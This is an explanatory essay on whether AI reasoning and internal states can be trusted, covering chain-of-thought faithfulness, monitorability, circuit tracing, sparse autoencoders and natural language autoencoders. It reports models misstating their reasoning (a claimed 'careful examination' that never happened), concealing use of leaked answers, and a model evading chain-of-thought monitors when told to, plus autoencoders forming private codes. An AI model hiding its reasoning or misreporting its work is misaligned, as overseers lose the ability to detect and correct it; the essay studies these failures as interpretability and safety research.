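Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the reasoning can misrepresent some of the steps. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem is to find the whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a "careful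 examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. The response contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. Models with extended thinking took such shortcuts less often.

A model can also need its written reasoning to reach an answer even if that reasoning isn't meant as an explanation. Du and colleagues cite Levy and colleagues (2025), who suggest treating a chain of thought as storage for the model's computation rather than as a message to a reader. The model may need to write down "51" for its next step, but a reader can't learn from that number why the model chose its method.

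Some researchers are trying to make models depend more on what they write. Jia and colleagues changed how training updates a model, for example by blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt during the update. In small models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, this made the reasoning more likely to reveal the use of a shortcut. Arcuschin and colleagues cite another method that trains models to mention such influences. It reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Other researchers reward reasoning that helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered questions.

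The necessity reply also becomes weaker if models can do more without writing. Du and colleagues measured the share of responses in which a correct answer was already more likely than not at the first step. That share rose from 24% to 61% when Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models they compared. They take this to mean that the stronger models had effectively solved more problems before they started writing. They may have, but the measurement doesn't establish it. Du and colleagues estimated the chance of success by letting the model write out the rest of its solution, so a model that always needed written working but always got it right would get the same result as one that had solved the problem beforehand. A clearer test would compare the same model's answers with and without written reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues also point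 to experimental designs in which a model reasons in its internal states and writes none of it down, so reading its text would reveal even less.

### Spotting problems and explaining answers

Written reasoning can help people find problems even when it leaves things out. If a model writes that it took the answer from a leaked file, a reader has good reason to investigate, but a reader learns much less from an ordinary derivation. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using written reasoning more to discount unreliable answers than to certify correct ones.

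How much less depends on the disclosure rate. Suppose a model uses a leaked answer in 10% of its tasks and never mentions one when it hasn't used it:

| How often the model mentions a leaked answer it used | Chance it used one, when the reasoning mentions none | Chance of at least one mention in ten uses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 25% | 8% | 94% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% |

The last column assumes that each mention is independent of the others. The top row is close to the best model in Young's study, the middle row matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the bottom row is like the models that Anthropic rewarded for following wrong hints. If a model mentions 25% of the leaked answers it uses, reasoning with no mention of a leak barely lowers the chance that this particular answer came from one, but someone who reads the reasoning from many tasks will probably discover that the model uses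 leaked answers. Reasoning that is far from good enough to explain one decision to the person it affects can therefore still be good enough for supervising the model, though at 2% it does neither well.

Developers now report their own models' monitorability, meaning how reliably someone who reads the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports lower monitorability than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" that appeared at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

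OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests in which researchers told Astra to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but not how often it conceals anything in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text. A better-behaved model has less to disclose, but that can't explain why Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when told to. OpenAI still monitors the chain of thought, but concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that don't depend on what it writes.

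## Does tracing the internal mechanism remove the problem?

Researchers can study a network's internals without relying on anything the model writes. They describe its activations in terms of readable features, use these to work out how the model reached an answer, and then change the features to see whether the output changes as expected. This test makes their explanation better evidence than a convincing story, because the prediction can fail. But the readable features usually belong to a second network trained to imitate parts of the first, so the lender's problem with surrogates can arise here too.

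### From activations to labelled features

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h and works out a strength for each of its features. It then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

strengths f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt activation = W₂f + b₂

Training sets the W's and b's. The function φ sets most of the strengths to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds when it is active. In a common version, training minimises

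squared reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that nothing in this formula rewards features that people can understand. Researchers hope that a short list of active features will be readable, and it often is.

A sparse autoencoder describes an internal state but doesn't show how the network computes the next one. A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to predict the output of one of the network's blocks of ordinary units from that block's input. The replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later blocks. In the 30-million-feature version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 features were active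 on an average token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

At this stage the features are only numbered directions, which are later labeled based on the texts that activate each one most. A label can accurately predict when a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature does, because it may describe something that is only correlated with the feature's real role.

### Drawing the graph

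An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Researchers keep the original model's attention weights fixed and substitute the transcoder for the blocks of ordinary units. The transcoder makes errors, so they add "error nodes" that supply whatever it missed. Every arrow in the graph then has a size:

influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B

The total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows that lead to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5. The arrow from "Texas" then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the other arrows contribute 1.5, the total is 3.5. If nothing else changed, removing "Texas" should reduce the total to 1.5.

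A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The default pruning in *Circuit Tracing* typically removes nine out of ten nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram of the groups.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the simplified graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital, and these two branches together produce "Austin".

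Lindsey and colleagues first tested the branches separately. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

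The swapped-in California features came from a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had an intermediate representation of the US state in question and that its answer depended on that representation. A model that had only memorised "Dallas, capital, Austin" would not be expected to respond this way. Swaps also worked for some places that aren't US states, but they needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit the mechanism less well.

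The swap doesn't measure how much the Texas step contributed to the original answer. The same study examined a model trained to have a set of quirks, including recommending chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features representing the quirks contributed only weakly, and other cooking features contributed more. Yet suppressing the quirk features changed the answer to "vegetables". A small contribution can decide an answer when the alternatives are close, so a changed answer doesn't show that the researchers found the main route to the original one. For the Dallas prompt, the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" may have contributed a good deal.

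The label "Texas" is also approximate. One feature in that group is active on text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question. The feature may do something quite different on another prompt.

### What the graphs leave out

Even on the roughly one quarter of prompts where the graphs were informative, Lindsey and colleagues captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. No single percentage measures how much of the computation a graph covers, but a test on a smaller, 18-layer model gives some indication. With the transcoder in place and no error nodes to correct it, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text might be higher.

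Fixing the attention weights removes part of the explanation. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". When the model correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the letter B to features that mark the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

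Sometimes a mechanism depends on features that are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what turned those features off, but the graph shows only active features. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

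The features can also be too narrow. In one test, the model completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. The same step may appear as different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

These omissions matter most when someone wants to conclude that a model is not doing something. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be quite likely to miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing suspicious should reduce concern only slightly.

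### The graph describes a substitute

With the error nodes added, the replacement model's output on the prompt is identical to the original's, compared with 95% agreement for the lender's surrogate. But the error nodes guarantee the exact match whatever the features represent, so it is not evidence that the two models use the same steps.

Making the same change to both models gives better evidence. In *Circuit Tracing*, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs therefore predict fairly well which influences are large. When researchers changed an internal state in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer, so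 a graph may be fairly reliable for neighbouring steps but much less reliable for a long chain.

Some of the intervention checks are also weaker than they look. Researchers often change a whole group of features at once, check only the direction of the effect, and use the layer where the effect is largest. They also hold earlier layers fixed in a way that guarantees some of the effects they measure inside the network will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the effect on the model's output, which is not guaranteed to agree.

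The cross-layer design can also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true circuit is known, and finds that a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps without changing the output. The penalty for active features can encourage this. If a model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, a transcoder might use one fewer active feature by letting "Dallas" write "Austin" directly into a later layer. So when a graph shows both a two-step route and a direct one, the direct route could be part of the model's computation or an artifact of the transcoder. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, in which cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

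*Circuit Tracing* acknowledges a similar case. When a prompt asked for the country that goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version merged those steps into its first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the repeated steps are part of how the original model works, the graph omits them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* concludes that interventions like the California swap reduce the surrogate problem without removing it. The features belong to the transcoder, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. That seems right, because the swap would probably have failed if the transcoder had badly misdescribed this step.

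### Good labels for random networks

A sparse autoencoder can also produce convincing features from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label the features. To score each label, they gave a language model the label and some texts with words marked, and asked in which texts the marked words fit the label.

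In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. A control used the trained network but replaced each word with fresh random numbers every time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect features that don't track anything.

A random network can pass the test because each word is still recognisable after the random layers, which is also why probes worked on random BERT. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature with the label "active on the word 'serendipitous'". The label would be accurate, but the feature would not be a result of training the network.

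Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual label scores missed. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. This is only a rough measure of abstraction, since the control's meaningless features also responded to many words. Still, the difference suggests that autoencoders pick up something training has added.

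### Features that matter less than they seem to

Even when training has produced a feature, the model may barely depend on it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Using an autoencoder, Munigety found features that were far more active for one name than for others. The model scored the right name higher than the other name by 3.73 on average, and removing one of these features reduced that gap by about 0.7. When Munigety removed fifteen of them together, the model still chose the right name on 98% of the prompts.

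The features that distinguished names most sharply tended to have less effect on the answer (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety changed the wording of the prompts, the features often stayed active in the same way but had much less effect. These results come from one small model, sixteen names and a single task, but they show that a close match between a feature and a concept is a poor guide to how much the model uses the feature.

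*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why. Ordinary prompts show how a model responds to the activations they produce. An intervention can push the activation in a direction that none of those prompts did. Two models that respond identically to every observed prompt can respond in opposite ways to that push, so no statistic calculated only from the observed activations and outputs can distinguish them.

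In one of their examples, a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard selection method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this case afterwards as an illustration, but the wider results are similar. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, they predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the score of the answer. Gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity directly, were right in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from a probe were right in only 17–35%, which is worse than random guessing. However, the probe looks only at the last position in the prompt, so it can predict no change for a feature that is active elsewhere.

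Researchers with access to the weights can calculate the gradients with one backward pass through the network per prompt, so they can choose features by their likely effect before testing them properly.

### Do the features survive a rewording?

If a label describes a step in the model's reasoning, it should usually still apply when someone rewords the sentence without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five open models, using sentences from Wikipedia that contained an ambiguous word. They made three kinds of paraphrase: replacing one earlier word with a synonym, replacing all the earlier content words, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after:

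overlap = number of features in both lists ÷ number of features in either list

The overlap is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share nothing. The results for the least stable layer of each network include:

| Model and surrogate | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
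| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, an overlap of 0.27 means eight or nine of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.05 means about two did. These were the lowest overlaps of any surrogate tested.

These overlaps come from a search over a range of activations, not just the activations of actual paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the paraphrases produced, found the lowest and highest value of each number, and searched between those limits for the state that changed the features most. If one paraphrase gives the values (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), the search can also use (1, 1), which neither produced. GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, so the search covers a vast range of combinations that may not correspond to any sentence. The table therefore shows how unstable the features could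 be within that range, and a typical rewording probably changes them less.

Some of the change in the features may also reflect a real change in what GPT-2 computes. Its next-token prediction changed on 21% of the mildest paraphrases. If a synonym changes the model's computation, a faithful list of features should change too.

To separate instability in the surrogate from instability in the model, Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed limit on how much the surrogate and the model can differ anywhere in the range. The calculation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers, so if an input lies between 1 and 2 and its weight is 3, the result must lie between 3 and 6. The limits were looser in later layers. The largest differences they could find also grew, which means the surrogates really do get worse with depth.

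They then retrained one layer of GPT-2's autoencoder to keep this difference small. The guaranteed limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which should make the description easier to read. In a separate test, retraining lowered the typical limit from about 320 to 95 when every number could vary by 0.1, but raised it from about 11 to 30 when every number could vary by only 0.01.

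After retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay on the list, though more may stay in practice. Ladner and Althoff think the remaining instability probably comes from GPT-2, which is plausible given the 21%. The retrained autoencoder is a more accurate substitute, but a label read from one sentence still may not apply to its paraphrase.

### Several algorithms in one small network

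Even if researchers could remove every error from the surrogate, they might still find several explanations that fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three units each. That network had learned the logic function XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only A is 1 or only B is:

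| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods give the same outputs but have different intermediate steps, so one might expect an intervention to distinguish them. In the usual test, a researcher runs the network on one input and replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. In the first method, with inputs 0 and 0, replacing "at least one" with its value from the run on 1 and 1 changes it from 0 to 1. "Not both" is still 1, so the output should become 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

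The researchers tested two candidate algorithms for XOR, and both scored 100% on the same network. Each algorithm also fitted in several places, with different groups of neurons representing its steps. When the researchers instead searched for circuits first and then interpreted them, they found the many perfect circuits mentioned earlier, and each circuit's neurons had several consistent interpretations.

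Two inputs allow only a few tests, and a larger task would rule out more candidate explanations. But a larger network also has far more candidates, and nobody can list them all. In the earlier example of a network with two internal parts, setting each part separately ruled out both false explanations. The XOR result shows that researchers can't count on interventions to do this, even when an explanation passes all the interventions it allows.

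According to the paper, someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Scientists also often accept several explanations of one thing when these answer different questions or describe different levels of detail. But the explanations of the XOR network answer the same question at the same level, and they contradict one another. An engineer who wanted to remove one step of the algorithm would have to know which neurons to change, and the explanations disagree about that.

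### Mappings that can find any algorithm

The problem gets much worse if researchers allow any mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal states and that each possible output has an internal state that can produce it.

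The mapping succeeds because it can run the algorithm itself. If every input produces a different internal state, a sufficiently complex mapping can identify the input from that state, run the algorithm on it and record the intermediate values. When a researcher changes one of those values, the mapping can compute the algorithm's new answer and select an internal state that makes the network give that answer. The result of every intervention then matches the algorithm, whatever the network normally does.

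Experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with language models that had random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. These scores reflect what the mapping has learned, so they aren't evidence of how the model finds the right name.

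Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that simple mappings can mislead too. They studied interventions on a subspace, meaning a chosen direction or set of directions in the activations. In a small made-up network that illustrates the problem, the input x is −1 or 1, and there are three internal numbers, w, u and v. Both w and u copy x, while v is always 0. The output is w + 2v, so u has no effect on it.

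Suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction along which u and v rise together. The pair (u, v) is (−1, 0) in the run with x = −1 and (1, 0) in the run with x = 1. Replacing the first run's position along the diagonal with the second run's adds 1 to both numbers, which gives (0, 1). The output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, which is the output for x = 1. The intervention worked by switching on v, which never changes in normal use. The network actually uses w, so the result wrongly suggests that it stores x along the diagonal. Swapping u and v separately would expose the mistake, because neither swap changes the output.

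### How far the replies go

Researchers who trace mechanisms can rightly reply that interventions at least catch false explanations, which sometimes changes researchers' minds. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the rhyme in a couplet only when it reached the end of the second line. The graph instead showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing it at other positions had no effect. Nobody could have learned this by reading the poem. However, they found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

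An explanation that passes these tests reliably predicts the effects of similar interventions on similar prompts, but other explanations may have passed them too. The reply is therefore strong on whether a particular step exists and weaker on what the whole algorithm is. Other groups can now run the same kind of test on open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several have built their own versions of the method.

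Another reply is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't run an algorithm on them. Sutter and colleagues find that a perfect match is then no longer guaranteed. But this helps only if networks store information in linear directions, and there is good evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, which a linear mapping would miss. More complex mappings might find them, but there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

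Comparing a trained network with a random one can help to choose between explanations. Sutter and colleagues found that as a language model learned the task with the names, simpler mappings became enough for a perfect match. If a simple mapping produces a match in the trained network but the same kind of mapping fails in a random one, that is much better evidence than a high score alone. It still doesn't guarantee a single explanation, since more than one of the XOR algorithms fitted even with a very restricted kind of mapping, to plain groups of neurons.

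The remaining option is to build networks that are easier to trace. Barez and colleagues describe several approaches, including training a network so that most of its weights are zero. Each unit then depends on only a few others, so researchers can follow the connections in the network itself without a transcoder, which would remove the surrogate gap. It wouldn't always settle what the units represent. The XOR network still allowed conflicting interpretations, even though it was so small that people could inspect all of its weights. Scale is the larger obstacle. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits directly in the original network don't yet work for the most capable language models, which is why researchers still use replacements.

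## Can a model's internal states be translated into plain language?

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs leave researchers with thousands of numbered features to label, group and interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes a model's activations in sentences, which people can read without a background in interpretability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method and applied it to four Claude models. But the descriptions contain many false statements, and the NLA is trained to improve a score that doesn't measure whether they are true.

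### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An NLA reads activations from one layer of a network, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Researchers make two copies of the network. The first, the describing model, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a passage about it. The second, the rebuilding model, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passage and tries to reproduce the original activation, without access to the text the network was processing.

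Unmodified copies fail at this. The describing model has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a text on Korean history that ended at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's list included the formal style of a chronicle and the need to finish the word "Joseon". The describing model learns to write such summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the rebuilding model learns to recover the activation from them. Claude receives only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the network's state contains.

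Reinforcement learning then replaces Claude's summaries with the describing model's own passages. For each activation h, the rebuilding model turns a passage into an estimate ĥ, and the describing model earns a higher reward the closer the estimate is. The rebuilding model trains on the same passages. Both reduce the same loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. Researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance explained:

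FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) ÷ (variance around the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, its FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

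Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that this objective doesn't require the passage to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from its style keep the English readable, but the training has no comparable safeguard to keep it true.

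To test whether the passages hid information in a code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. However, paraphrasing preserves false claims, so this check would miss a code made of false statements.

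### Does the text depend on the activation?

The describing model is a full language model and could write a convincing paragraph from very little information. To test whether it uses the activation, researchers can keep the prompt the same and change the network. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of open models, with each copy trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The prompts contained none of these words. NLAs trained only on the original models named a copy's own word at 12–25% of prompt positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The prompt can't account for this difference, so the word must have come from the activations.

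The descriptions also change as expected when activations are added and subtracted. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* with analogies like "king − man + woman", where the expected answer is "queen". Given the combined activation, the NLAs for four open models named the expected word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

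Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further and edited descriptions to change what a model wrote. They used the couplet in which Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing "rabbit" in advance. In Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", passed both versions through the rebuilding model and added the difference to Claude's state at the line break:

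new state = old state + strength × (state rebuilt from edited text − state rebuilt from original text)

This worked about half the time. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", for example, but other attempts came out garbled. Replacing the state entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Haiku model, using an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning. The choice of layer may therefore partly explain the failure on Opus 4.6.

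Because the edited text contained "mouse", the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, Claude almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description produced a direction that made odd answers more common than a random direction did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

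### How much of the text is false?

Readers can check an NLA's claims about the text the network was processing. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% about a named entity and 24% about a specific detail. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several nearby positions were more likely to be true, so they look for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single statements.

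The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the NLAs' claims with the text. Depending on the NLA, 76–93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

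Even so, a language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. The invented surname "Ellzell" suggests how false text can be informative, since it shares its ending with "Grizzell".

Findings differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. The two groups used different models and judges, so both findings may be right.

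Lek and colleagues also propose Flow-NLA, a version with a new reward. It gives the rebuilding model a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. A description can then be rewarded for ruling out possibilities, even if it doesn't improve the single best guess. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Flow-NLA reduced the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted from 78% with the ordinary reward to 61%, and its descriptions were about as useful for prediction.

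### Starting from descriptions that are wrong

If the describing model begins by imitating Claude's guesses, its later descriptions might depend more on Claude than on the network. In a July 2026 experiment that Lek and colleagues cite, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the guesses.

Researchers first added a sentence to every summary calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed it from all the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 steps. They then had Claude add fond metaphorical references to Carthage to the summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. Training therefore removes material that doesn't help the rebuilding model.

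For the main experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write deliberately implausible summaries. They trained one NLA from these and another from normal summaries, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims each made about 1,000 new texts:

| | Normal start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |
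| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |

"Plausible" here means that a claim agrees with the text, not that it convinces a reader. Nobody has a record of what the network was computing, so the text is the only standard available. It is imperfect because a claim can agree with the text even if the activation doesn't contain that information, and if the network had misread the text, an accurate description of its state would disagree with the text.

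The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. No one could tell from the FVE scores alone that more than 99% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible than they were after the warm start.

Zhang and Turner suggest two causes. First, a few true details may account for most of the score. Even when told to be implausible, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the last word contributes most to the reconstruction. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary systematically with the text. If Claude tended to invent cookbooks when the text was about exercise, the rebuilding model could learn that "cookbook" indicates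 exercise.

There is some evidence for both. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. The reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. But the reconstruction score survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the gist.

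Dingeto also trained NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the two models developed codes, meaning false words that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained rebuilding model still used the true words but mostly ignored the false ones, so the codes worked only between models trained together.

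Zhang and Turner's main result comes from one small, fairly old model, and they trained on 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's recipe. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims, so larger models may produce much better descriptions, and an implausible start might harm those descriptions less. Its FVE was lower, at 0.61, which is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

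### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description of a network's internal state can be right about the text and still be wrong about what the network is doing with it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that reconstructing the state from its description doesn't test claims about what the network is doing. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list identifies the activation and may be enough to rebuild it. Replacing the interpretation with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. A false explanation would therefore score as well as a true one if it led to an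 equally accurate reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but all the claims they deleted were about the text. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if the score rewards closeness and not truth.

In the steering experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" changed Claude's answers, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word picked out a different state, and that Claude responded to it much as it might to a prompt saying that even numbers were penalised. This shows that the state influences the choice of number, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

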